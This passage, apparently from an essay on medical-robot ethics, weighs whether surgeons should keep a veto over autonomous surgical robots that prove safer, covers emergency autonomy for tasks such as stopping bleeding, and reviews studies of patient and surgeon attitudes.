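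Suppose a robot working alone would seriously injure 10 patients in 10,000. A supervising surgeon who can overrule the robot prevents five of these injuries, but also wrongly overrules it in 1% of the operations that were going well, or about 100. If a tenth of those interventions cause a serious injury, they add ten injuries, and the total rises from 10 to 15.

The problem gets worse as the robot improves. If the robot would injure only one patient in 10,000, the veto prevents an average of half an injury per 10,000 patients but still causes about ten. With these figures, the veto prevents more injuries than it causes only if the robot's own injury rate is above about 20 per 10,000. Ficuciello and colleagues recognise a version of this conflict. When a robot can plan and act faster than a person, patients might do better if it acts by default and the surgeon has only a brief chance to stop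 it.

One reply is that "reliably better" applies only to the kinds of cases in which the robot has been tested, and its trials may have excluded difficult anatomy. This is a good reason to keep the surgeon's veto in untested kinds of cases, where the surgeon can at least slow down, order an X-ray or call a colleague, but a much weaker reason to keep it in the kinds that have been tested.

Another reply is that surgery requires consent, and a patient may refuse an autonomous robot even if it is safer, just as patients may refuse other treatments that would help them. But this protects the patient's choice, not the surgeon's, so a well-informed patient could also ask the surgeon not to interfere with the robot.

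The last reply is that surgeons could lose their skills, as Bainbridge described, leaving nobody able to take over when a robot fails. This is a serious argument for keeping surgeons in practice, but not for the veto itself. A surgeon who is out of practice will catch fewer real errors and may make more bad interventions, so the veto becomes more harmful as skill declines. Hospitals that want to keep the veto have to pay for the practice surgeons need to use it well.

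SRT-H's eight successes are far too few to show that a robot is safer than a surgeon on soft tissue, so the objection's main premise does not yet hold there. If a robot later proves safer over thousands of varied operations, hospitals should first measure whether surgeons' interventions help or harm. They should then restrict the veto for the steps where interventions do more harm, because keeping it there on principle would mean accepting avoidable injuries.

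### Emergencies with no surgeon

When no surgeon can arrive in time, the alternative to the robot may be no operation. If an untreated bleed kills 80% of patients and a robot could save half of those who would otherwise die, it would be worth using even if it performed far worse than a surgeon. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* lists operating in such emergencies as a long-term aim of the field.

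Ficuciello and colleagues propose a new level of autonomy for emergencies, "restricted unconditional autonomy", between levels 3 and 4. The robot would choose and carry out one limited task without anyone's approval. Their example is stopping severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, by working from inside the vessel. No surgical robot has this authority yet, though implanted defibrillators have something similar. A later chapter, *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024), again identifies emergency surgery as an area where human control may conflict with the patient's interests.

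Today's robots could not do this work on soft tissue, since even SRT-H and the rabbit appendix robot needed people to set up their procedures. A patient would also need an anaesthetic and someone to handle whatever the robot could not. If those staff are present and the network is good, a remote surgeon may be a better option.

An exception that allows a robot to act alone in an emergency could also be used too widely. A hospital that cut its night-time surgical staff could truthfully say at 3 a.m. that no surgeon was available. Any such rule should therefore exclude shortages that the hospital could reasonably have prevented, and should require the team to call a surgeon while the robot acts.

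### What patients and the public expect

In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, participants wanted to know which parts of the operation the surgeon would perform and which the robot would. They wanted the surgeon there partly because they thought the robot could make the operation riskier. The study was qualitative, so it helps explain what patients care about but not how common each view is. Participants were also considering robots without a long safety record, and they might accept less supervision of one that had been used safely on thousands of people.

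*Autonomous Robotic Surgery* reports a much larger survey, with more than 10,900 responses from around the world, on who is to blame when a fully autonomous surgical robot harms someone. Respondents were divided, and they assigned some blame to the surgeon even when the surgeon had played no part in the decision. The robot was hypothetical, and people may assign blame differently after a real death. But the result suggests that surgeons would face public anger over decisions they had handed to a machine.

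Surgeons' opinions may change quickly as the technology does. *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 survey of German surgeons, described fully autonomous surgery as a possibility for "the far future", three years before SRT-H clipped and cut its first test ducts. Such surveys would be more useful if they asked about particular decisions, because a surgeon might gladly let a robot stitch but refuse to let it decide how much of a patient's bowel to remove.
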